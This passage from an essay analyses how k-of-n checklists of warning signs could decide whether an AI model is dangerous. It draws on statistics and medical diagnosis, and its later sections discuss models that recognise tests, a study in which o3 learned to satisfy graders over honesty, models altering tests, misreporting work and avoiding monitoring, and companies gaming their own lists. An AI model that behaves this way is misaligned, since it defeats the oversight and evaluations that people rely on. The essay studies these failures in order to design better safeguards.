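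| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 6 | 99.9% | 46.9% | 10% | 0 | 445 |
| Any 2 of 6 | 98.9% | 11.4% | 31% | 1 | 109 |
| Any 3 of 6 | 93.0% | 1.6% | 76% | 4 | 15 |
| Any 4 of 6 | 74.4% | 0.1% | 97% | 13 | 1 |
| Any 5 of 6 | 42.0% | under 0.1% | over 99% | 29 | 0 |
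| All 6 | 11.8% | under 0.1% | over 99% | 44 | 0 |

A single indicator would catch 70% of dangerous models and flag 10% of safe ones. Requiring any three of six such indicators would catch more of the dangerous models and flag fewer of the safe ones. Counting is attractive mainly because it can combine several mediocre tests into a good one.

Requiring only one of the six signs flags almost half of the safe models, while requiring all six misses 44 out of 50 dangerous models. The high miss rate doesn't count against Google DeepMind's all-of-n rule, because that rule lists steps that an attack needs, whereas the six signs here are evidence of danger.

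The results depend heavily on how well each indicator separates dangerous models from safe ones. If each indicator were present in 50% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, a threshold of any three of six would catch only 66% of dangerous models and would flag 10% of safe ones. About three in four flagged models would then be safe.

### When counting is the best possible rule

Each sign's contribution is easier to see in odds. If 5% of models are dangerous, the odds that a given model is dangerous are 1 to 19. Finding a sign multiplies these odds by 7, because the sign is seven times as common in dangerous models (0.7 / 0.1). Looking for a sign and not finding it divides the odds by 3, because safe models are three times as likely to lack it (0.9 / 0.3). A model with one more sign than another therefore has odds 21 times as high (7 × 3).

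| Signs present | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 99.7% |
| 6 | over 99.9% |

If the six signs are equally reliable and independent, someone who knows only how many a model shows can judge it as well as someone who knows which ones. No other way of combining the six ticks could therefore be more accurate than a count with the right cut-off. *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) gives the same result for sensor networks, where a k-of-n rule is the best way to combine the votes of identical, independent sensors.

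For signs that differ in quality, let pᵢ be the share of dangerous models that show sign i and qᵢ the share of safe ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of danger = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

wᵢ = ln [ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ]

As before, xᵢ is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if absent. The constant covers the base rate and the effect of finding no signs. If every weight wᵢ is the same, the sum is the count multiplied by that weight. Otherwise, the best rule is a points total in which some signs are worth more than others.

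*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes this weighted sum as the optimal rule for combining yes-or-no reports from sensors. The rule requires that the sensors be independent within each group and that each one's reliability be known. When sensors aren't equally reliable, the paper regards giving them equal votes as a choice made for simplicity. The weighted sum is optimal only for the yes-or-no reports, not for the measurements behind them.

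The next table applies the formula to four invented signs. The last column sets a sign from the original list at one point.

| Sign | Dangerous models that show it | Safe models that show it | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the original six | 70% | 10% | 3.04 | 1 |
| A more common sign | 90% | 30% | 3.04 | 1 |
| A vague sign | 60% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| A break-in at a real company | 30% | 0.1% | 6.06 | 2 |

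The first two signs deserve the same weight even though one is more common than the other, so the condition that signs be "equally informative" is easier to meet than it sounds. The break-in should count as much as two ordinary signs even though most dangerous models never commit one, which is also why its absence is hardly reassuring. A sign that no safe model could ever show would have infinite weight, and seeing it should be enough to classify a model as dangerous.

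Psychiatrists have tried giving some symptoms more weight than others. Until 2013 the DSM's criteria for schizophrenia normally required two characteristic symptoms, but one delusion was enough if it was bizarre. DSM-5 dropped the exception, partly because clinicians couldn't agree on which delusions were bizarre. If an AI developer gave double points for a "serious" break-in, its evaluators might likewise disagree about which break-ins were serious.

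The same mathematics applies to a panel of assessors who vote on whether a model is dangerous. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) explains that an assessor who is right with probability p should get a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)) if the assessors judge independently and danger and safety are equally likely beforehand. The weight is 2.20 for an assessor who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one assessor of the first kind should outvote five of the second.

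### How much equal weights lose

Nobody knows the true weights for the warning signs of a dangerous AI model. If a developer had seen ten dangerous models and seven had shown a certain sign, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of dangerous models with that sign would run from about 35% to 93%. Berend and Kontorovich note that when the accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for all their possible values.

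Equal weights may not reduce accuracy much. A list might have three strong signs, each present in 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and three weak signs, each present in 50% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. The formula gives a strong sign about three times the weight of a weak one.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 6, all signs equal | 89.7% | 2.5% |
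| At least 5 points, with 3 for a strong sign and 1 for a weak one | 94.4% | 2.1% |

The weighted rule is better on both measures and misses about half as many dangerous models as the plain count. But the plain count is still far better than any of the six signs alone, and it requires no estimates.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared equal weights with weights fitted to data and with human judges. The figures below are correlations between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect. The fitted weights were fitted on one part of the data and tested on another.

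| What they predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 students, with judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the average judge in every case, and better than fitted weights in every case except the psychiatric one. That case also had the most data, with about 78 patients for each of the 11 test scores. The students' grades were predicted from ten variables, with only nine students for each. With so little data, fitted weights partly reflect chance. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per variable before using fitted weights. Six indicators would therefore require 90 to 120 models known to be dangerous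 or safe, and only a few dozen frontier models exist.

Dawes also recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which variables matter and in which direction. AI developers are in a similar position. In one of Dawes's examples, police and civil-liberties groups in Denver disagreed about which bullet officers should carry. They couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury and the danger to bystanders, so researchers weighted the three equally and had ballistics experts rate each bullet. The city adopted a bullet that had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury. A developer and a regulator who can't agree on weights could also use equal ones.

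But Dawes added up full scores, such as a student's grade average, whereas a checklist first turns each score into a yes or a no. The study is therefore much better evidence for equal weights than for yes-or-no scoring. It also doesn't cover a list that mixes strong evidence, such as a break-in at a real company, with weak evidence, such as a vague sign that 40% of safe models show.

### Formulas and experts

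The usual alternative to counting is holistic judgment. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) calls this the clinical method, as opposed to the mechanical method, in which a formula produces the answer.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons of clinicians and formulas in a 1954 book and found that the formulas predicted better. According to Dawes, nobody in the next 25 years found a case where clinicians did better with the same information. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In many of the other studies, clinicians did about as well.

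Dawes thinks this is because experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at adding it up. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. The AI equivalent would be to have experts read the transcripts and judge each sign, then calculate the total from those judgments.

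On this evidence, I think counting has a real advantage over a committee's impression, but a smaller one than the reader might conclude from the numbers alone. The formulas predicted outcomes that researchers could later look up, such as grades, diagnoses and deaths, so someone would have found out if a formula was poor. A developer may never learn whether the models it cleared were dangerous, so a bad checklist could stay in use for years.

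The comparisons also gave the formula and the expert the same information. But an expert who assesses an AI model can notice behavior that isn't on the list, such as talking a tester out of a password in the earlier example. Dawes also measured success by correlation, which Remus and Jenicke thought inappropriate because it leaves out how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve picking the best candidates from a group, which requires only a good ranking. That reply doesn't help an AI developer that has to decide whether one particular model is too dangerous to release.

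### Choosing k from costs

Let C be the cost of a false alarm, such as a delayed release or safeguards that a safe model didn't need. Let M be the cost of a miss. If the chance that a model is dangerous is P, responding to it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C, and not responding has an expected cost of P × M. The developer should respond when the second is larger:

P × M > (1 − P) × C, which is the same as P > C / (C + M)

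Doctors have used this reasoning since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original formula, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with M and H with C gives the formula above.

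If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should respond when the chance of danger is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the six-sign example, a model with two signs has a 3.1% chance of being dangerous and a model with three has a 40% chance, so k should be three. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%, and two signs are enough.

| How many times as costly a miss is | Best cut-off |
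|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 | 4 or more signs |
| 1.5 to 31 | 3 signs |
| 31 to 660 | 2 signs |
| 660 to about 13,900 | 1 sign |
| More than about 13,900 | Treat every model as dangerous |

The ranges are wide because each sign changes the odds so much. People can disagree by a factor of ten about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and still choose the same cut-off, so a rough estimate can be enough. Large disagreements about the base rate also change the cut-off only slightly. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, someone who thinks 1% of models are dangerous should require three signs, while someone who thinks 20% are should require two.

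The share of flagged models that are dangerous is a poor guide to where to set the cut-off. Under "any two of six", that share is 31%, far above the 4.8% bar, but most of the dangerous models flagged have three or more signs, so a cut-off of three would catch them too. Lowering k from three to two adds only the models with exactly two signs, and 3.1% of those are dangerous, which is below the bar. For every 1,000 models assessed, the change would catch about three more dangerous ones and flag about 94 more safe ones. That is worth doing if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 20 times as bad.

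M is easy to overstate. It should include only the harm that a response would prevent, so if stronger safeguards would stop half of all attacks, M should count only that half. M also depends on what "dangerous" means. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula counts outcomes twice when the disease is defined by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. If "dangerous" means that a model *could* help someone make a biological weapon, then M is the harm from a biological attack multiplied by the chance that someone would actually use an unguarded model to carry one out.

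A developer can also run another test before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for this choice in medicine. Below the lower one doctors should do nothing, above the upper one they should treat without further testing, and in between they should test. A seventh indicator as good as the other six shows how this works when misses are 20 times as costly:

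- A model with one sign would have a 1% chance of being dangerous even if the seventh sign turned up. The developer still wouldn't respond, so the test would be a waste.
- A model with three signs would have an 18% chance even if the seventh sign were absent. The developer should respond anyway.
- A model with two signs would have an 18% chance with the seventh sign and a 1% chance without it, so here the test decides the matter.

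About one model in ten has exactly two signs, so the developer could save its most expensive tests for those models. This assumes that a seventh test would be as independent as the first six, which is the weakest assumption in the example.

### A shared blind spot

Now suppose that 20% of dangerous models show none of the six indicators, perhaps because they recognise tests and behave well in them. The other 80%, and all the safe models, behave as before.

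| Rule | Sensitivity without the blind spot | Sensitivity with it |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 6 | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Any 2 of 6 | 98.9% | 79.1% |
| Any 3 of 6 | 93.0% | 74.4% |
| Any 4 of 6 | 74.4% | 59.5% |

Sensitivity can't exceed 80% whatever k is, because a model with no signs can't meet any cut-off. Lowering k from two to one raises sensitivity by less than one percentage point but raises the false-positive rate from 11% to 47%.

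The blind spot also raises the chance that a model with no signs is dangerous from about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 50. For a model with exactly one sign, the chance is only about 1 in 800, because seeing even one sign means that the blind spot isn't hiding the others. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should respond to models with no signs and to models with two or more, but not to models with one, a pattern that no k-of-n rule can produce. However, over half of all safe models also show no signs, so it would make more sense to look for a different kind of test than to restrict every model with no signs.

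Swedish doctors discovered a blind spot like this in 2006. Chlamydia cases in the county of Halland had unexpectedly fallen by 25%, according to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*. Researchers retested samples with a method that looked for a different gene, and 13% were positive on that test only. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) explains that a new variant of the bacterium lacked a stretch of DNA that widely used tests from Abbott and Roche both relied on. A clinic that ran both tests on a patient with the variant would have got two negative results and been more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

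The variant had probably been spreading for several years. People with false negative results went untreated and infected others, and by the time the variant was discovered, it caused up to 64% of chlamydia cases in some areas, according to *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*. The falling case numbers had looked like good news. In 2008 both manufacturers released tests that also detected a second target.

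### Why more of the same doesn't help

A developer worried about missing dangerous models might double its list from six indicators to twelve. If all twelve were independent, a threshold of any five would catch 99.1% of dangerous models and flag only 0.4% of safe ones, a big improvement on any three of six. But if the new tests share the blind spot of the first six, sensitivity rises only from 74.4% to 79.2%, because the extra tests compensate for random errors but not for the shared one.

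Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use similar arithmetic for safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions in which they might fail. They left safety tests out of the comparison, so it offers no direct evidence about a list of test results.

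Studies of AI judges come closer. Developers often have language models grade the answers of other models, and use several judges in the hope that they will correct one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine such judges made the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts this overlap into the number of independent judges who would provide as much evidence:

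effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. With a hundred judges and the same correlation, it would be only 2.5, and adding more judges could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Other panels of AI judges also shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels, and together they gave about as much information as 2.6 independent judges. Judges from the same family of models had more errors in common (0.53) than judges from different families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges gave as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.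 These judges were grading ordinary answers and labels, and the errors of tests for dangerous abilities might overlap more or less. To measure the overlap among its own tests, a developer would need to know which models the tests had misjudged.

Several signs can also give false alarms for the same reason. If a fault in the test software set off all six signs in 5% of safe models, no cut-off could bring the false-positive rate below 5%. Under "any three of six", the share of flagged models that are dangerous would fall from 76% to 43%. Shared false alarms are less worrying than shared misses, because engineers will investigate a safe model with six signs and may well find the fault, but they have no reason to investigate a dangerous model with none.

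A test that works in a different way, like the Swedish test for another gene, helps against a blind spot, but adding it to the count isn't enough. Suppose a seventh indicator works even in the blind spot, and is again present in 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Under "any three of seven", dangerous models in the blind spot would show at most one indicator, so they would still pass.

The new test can catch them only if it can trigger a response by itself. The rule "any three of the first six, or the seventh" would raise sensitivity from 74% to 92%, but it would also raise the false-positive rate from 1.6% to 11.4%, because the seventh test alone would flag one safe model in ten. If that test wrongly flagged only 1% of safe models, the overall false-positive rate would be 2.6%. A test that can trigger a response alone therefore has to be much more reliable than one that only adds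 to the count.

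## Can models or companies influence the indicators?

A count's accuracy depends on how often each sign appears in dangerous models and in safe ones, and those rates can change once people know which signs are on the list. The DSM's criteria are public, so anyone who wants a diagnosis can look up which symptoms to report. A developer's staff could likewise read a published risk checklist, and the developer's models might learn it from public text in their training data.

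### When something depends on the diagnosis

Some patients fake or exaggerate symptoms to get money, time off work or a lighter sentence. Estimates in *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology* put the share who probably do so at 30% in disability cases, 29% in personal injury cases and 19% in criminal cases, but only 8% in medical cases.

Clinicians are bad at noticing faked symptoms. *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes a study in which six actors pretended to have post-traumatic stress disorder at a treatment facility. At first the clinicians didn't detect them. Once the clinicians knew that some patients were faking, they identified half of the actors but also misjudged 57% of the genuine patients, which is slightly worse than guessing at random. Six actors is a tiny sample, but a review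 of 12 studies also urged clinicians to be less sure of their judgment.

Psychologists therefore use validity tests. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* divides these into tests of whether someone's performance is credible and tests of whether their reported symptoms are. According to *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder*, a person can fail a performance test by scoring worse than chance. Suppose a claimant who reports severe memory loss sees 50 pictures and then picks each one out of a pair. Someone with no memory at all would get about 25 right by guessing, and would get 15 or fewer only about once in 300 attempts. A score of 12 suggests that the claimant recognised the right answers and avoided them.

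That check would also expose an AI model that clumsily underperformed on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. It wouldn't help with hidden misalignment, in which a model may give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

Doctors respond to incentives too. Rost and colleagues surveyed 444 American primary care doctors for *The Deliberate Misdiagnosis of Major Depression in Primary Care* (1994). About half said that in the previous two weeks they had recorded a different diagnosis for at least one patient who they knew met the criteria for major depression. Common reasons were doubt about the diagnosis and trouble getting insurers to pay for treating depression. A count of cases from those records would have been too low, even if the doctors had judged every symptom correctly.

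A developer could make its models look safer by rewriting its checklist, just as a change in diagnostic criteria can change the number of cases without any change in the patients. Until 2013, a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder required some symptoms before the age of 7. DSM-5 raised this to 12. *Impact of the DSM-5 Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Age-of-Onset Criterion in the US Adolescent Population* (Vande Voort et al., 2014) applied both rules to the same survey of 12- to 15-year-olds and found a prevalence of 7.4% under the old rule and 10.8% under the new one. An earlier British study that followed children as they grew up had found that the change would add only about 0.1 percentage points, so the effect of rewriting a criterion can be hard to predict. The new age may well be the better one, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might think that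 the disorder had become more common.

### Models that recognise a test

Like patients in a psychiatric assessment, AI models can often tell when they are being assessed. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

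A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and training can encourage it to do so. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

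Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that follows its developer's wishes from one that tries to satisfy the grader. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. The second copy would break the promise more often if the model followed the leadership's preferences, and the first copy would break it more often if the model followed the grader's.

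| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader far more often than the early one. The right-hand percentages are the worrying ones for a checklist. In a safety test that the model expects to reward honesty, the late version would look better than the early one, breaking its promise 9% of the time instead of 24%. An assessor who ran only that test would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

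The same trend appeared across 14 programming evaluations with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left out the grader, the model's preference changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the model was learning about graders specifically, not just becoming more obedient. But the tests used versions of o3 without safety training and covered only programming, so the percentages may not apply to released models. More recent models show some of the same awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader that it never mentioned in its written reasoning.

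### What a missing sign means

In the six-sign example, each sign was present in 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so looking for a sign and not finding it divided the odds of danger by three. If half of the dangerous models that would have shown a sign recognise the test and don't show it, the sign appears in only 35% of dangerous models. Not finding it then divides the odds by about 1.4 (0.90 / 0.65), which lowers a 5% chance of danger to 3.7%, rather than 1.7%. Finding it still multiplies the odds by 3.5, so a clean result becomes almost uninformative well before a bad result does. The problem is worse if the same models recognise every test, because all the tests then miss those models and no cut-off can correct for that.

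Models can probably distort signs of capability less than signs of misalignment. A model can't fake the discovery of an unknown flaw in an operating system, because an assessor can check that the flaw exists. It may get an undeserved score by cheating, but that is worth knowing too. A model that wants to please its grader has a strong incentive to show what it can do if it thinks the test rewards success, but also to look honest in a test of honesty. A rule that counts both kinds of sign would treat three missing signs of hacking ability and three missing signs of deceit as equally reassuring, although the first three are much better evidence.

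### Training until the signs disappear

A developer can also remove signs without any bad intentions, for example by training a model not to alter tests. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only change what the model believes graders reward in that setting, and leave its underlying preferences as they were. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those preferences have changed. Cotra (2026) makes this complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* about the alignment benchmarks that companies publish, since training may simply have taught the models to game them.

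A particular weakness of k-of-n rules is that the developer can choose which sign to remove. Suppose a model meets a three-of-six rule because it alters tests, reports work it hasn't done and tries to avoid monitoring. The false reports are probably the easiest of the three to correct. Once they stop, the model shows only two signs and falls below the threshold, though it still tries to avoid monitoring. Developers under pressure to release would tend to fix whichever signs are easiest, and after a few models the remaining signs would be the ones hardest to correct.

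Holistic judgment gives developers no such fixed target. An expert who reads that a model has stopped making false reports but still avoids monitoring won't be very reassured. But if developers train a model on the experts' verdicts, it could learn what impresses experts, and this would be harder to notice because the experts' criteria were never written down.

### Who writes, scores and rewrites the list

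Companies have more to gain from a low count than their models do. Under Anthropic's policy before February 2026, crossing the next thresholds could have required the company to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that this gave it an incentive not to declare them crossed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't easily check this, and people under pressure are poor judges of how it affects them.

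The rewrite reduced the pressure by dropping the commitment to pause. Karnofsky argues that a company can report risks more honestly when the consequences of reporting them are less extreme. That is plausible, and doctors might also have recorded more depression if insurers had paid for it. But a threshold protects nobody if crossing it has no consequences for the company. A company can even have an incentive to report that it has crossed one. Anthropic told prospective investors where it stood on its automated-research threshold, and dramatic acceleration may worry them but may also make them want to buy shares in the company.

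A company that chooses its own checklist items can leave out those its next model is likely to meet. It makes this choice only once, though, and critics can object to it before any results exist. If the company uses holistic judgment instead, it can decide after the tests which results to emphasise, but it can't dismiss a break-in merely because break-ins weren't on a list.

The count also depends on how assessors judge doubtful items. Suppose a model clearly shows two of six signs, and two more are doubtful. If assessors would tick each doubtful sign half the time, independently, the model has a 75% chance of reaching a count of three. If they lean slightly towards the company and tick each one 30% of the time, the chance falls to 51%. Someone looking at a single item would probably not notice the bias. An auditor could rescore the two doubtful items, but would have much less to re-examine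 if a committee had given only an overall impression.

Finally, a company may rewrite the list. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also have the final say on risk assessments, propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As internal checks, at least 200 employees must receive the full risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. A change to a numbered list is easy to see, but a committee can become more tolerant over the years without any change to the written standard.

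### Making the list harder to game

Keeping the items secret or changing them often would prevent developers from training against particular items and models from learning them from public text. But a secret list loses much of a checklist's appeal, because outsiders can't confirm that the company chose it before seeing the results. Changing the items also makes it hard to compare counts from different years. And secrecy does little about a model that has learned to recognise tests in general.

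Outside assessors could hold the secret list or score a public one. Their independence has recently improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

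Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access, and METR itself says that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, and after criticising the February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version. This is good evidence that METR is candid, but not of what it would do if it were about to lose its access for being candid.

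Cotra raises the more basic difficulty that companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. A checklist would help here, because an outsider can check a claim like "the model altered a test in 12 of 500 tasks" by rerunning the tasks, but has no such way to check "the risk is low".

Indicators could also come from real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. People learned more from the July break-in at Hugging Face than from many benchmark scores. But such evidence may arrive only after the harm, and the company usually owns the logs. A rule that counted incidents would also penalise companies that look harder, because they would find more. Suppose two companies each have a model that misbehaves once in every million conversations and has 100 million conversations a month. A company that checks all of them should find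 about 100 incidents, while one that checks 1% should find about one. Real use also doesn't remove the incentive to please, because a model may treat the software that monitors it as another grader.

The last safeguard is a public record of every change to the list. Anthropic already promises to publish each new version of its policy, with a log of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect. This record is useful, but as of version 3.3, Anthropic had offered marked-up comparisons for four of the seven revisions, and not for version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. Readers can therefore see that an item was removed but not know why, and if a change is published on the day it takes effect, they have no time to object beforehand.

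But Karnofsky warns that if outsiders treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will keep bad rules, and staff who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. This standard is fair, but someone has to judge which reasons are bad, and at present the company mostly judges its own. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework", since Anthropic has to commission an outside review only in narrow cases.

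## Which rules would keep the benefits of a checklist?

The benefits of a checklist come mostly from writing it down in advance. A rule written in advance can still give some signs more weight than others, and the decision doesn't have to depend on the total alone.

A plain count is one of at least six designs. A developer could also require one particular sign, let one decisive sign override the count, or give some signs more points than others. It could use a low count to trigger a full assessment, or use the list only as a source of questions for a written argument that the model is safe. Doctors have used several of these designs for decades.

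The calculations below extend the invented six-sign example. As before, each sign appears in 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. In the calculations that include the blind spot, it again hides all six signs in 20% of dangerous models.

### Requiring a core sign

The depression rule requires low mood or loss of interest as well as a minimum number of symptoms. A developer could similarly require any three of the six signs, including at least one of two core signs. If the core signs are no more common than the others, this lowers sensitivity from 93.0% to 87.1%, while the false-positive rate falls only from 1.6% to 1.3%. Requiring one specific sign lowers sensitivity much further, to 67.8%, because 30% of dangerous models lack that sign.

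A required sign should be one that nearly every dangerous model shows, even if many safe models show it too. Suppose a seventh sign appears in 98% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Requiring it along with any three of the original six would cut the false-positive rate to 0.5% and still catch 91.1% of dangerous models.

For sabotage, the required sign might be the ability to work for long periods without human help. It is harder to think of one for misalignment in general, since a misaligned model could be honest or lazy. If the experts are wrong that every dangerous model has the required sign, a dangerous model without it will pass, however many other signs it has.

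### Letting one sign override the count

Suppose there is a decisive sign, such as a serious attempt to disable monitoring in real use, that appears in 40% of dangerous models and 0.5% of safe ones. The rule "any three of six, or the decisive sign" catches 95.8% of dangerous models and flags 2.1% of safe ones. If the decisive sign still appears in models with the blind spot, the rule catches about 85% of dangerous models, compared with 74% for the count alone.

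British hospitals use a rule like this to notice when patients are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current version. Nurses record a patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each gets 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, and patients who need extra oxygen get two more. Patients who score five or more in total should get an urgent review, and those who score seven or more should get an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A patient with a single reading that scores 3 should also get an urgent review, even if everything else is normal.

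In the first version, from 2012, a red reading counted the same as a total of five. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested that choice in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, using 942,887 sets of readings from Portsmouth's hospitals and checking for death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. Alerting doctors to red readings as well as totals of five would have raised the number of alerts from 220 to 307 a day, and the share of these events that followed an alert from 93.6% to 96.3%. That is roughly 1,000 extra alerts for each extra event that followed an alert, compared with about 74 alerts per event using the total alone.

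The College therefore gave a red reading less weight than a total of five, though a red reading should still prompt a review. In sepsis guidance, according to Primary Care Notebook, a red reading moves a patient with a total of three or four into the moderate-risk group, and a patient with five or six into the high-risk group. A decisive sign could likewise move an AI model up one tier without triggering the most drastic response.

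Jarvis and colleagues thought the level for a red reading was too low, but still suggested an override for more extreme readings. The AI example shows why an override sign should be rare among safe models. For every 1,000 models, adding a decisive sign that appears in 0.5% of safe models catches about 1.4 more dangerous ones and flags about five more safe ones. If the sign appeared in 5% of safe models, it would flag about 47 more safe ones instead of five, and catch the same number of dangerous ones. Breaking into a computer when a tester asks is probably too common among capable models to be an override for misalignment, but breaking into a real company when nobody asked might be rare enough.

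However, the Portsmouth study may underrate the danger of red readings. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal reading is easy to notice and often easy to treat. If staff rescued those patients, the readings would look less dangerous than they were. AI developers will face the same problem, because harm will rarely follow a warning sign if engineers always fix the underlying problem at once.

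NEWS2 also has an override, under which staff who are worried about a patient should call for an urgent review whatever the score. An AI developer could likewise let any assessor demand a full review of a model, even if it shows no signs, without letting anyone reduce the response below what the count requires.

### How well NEWS2 works

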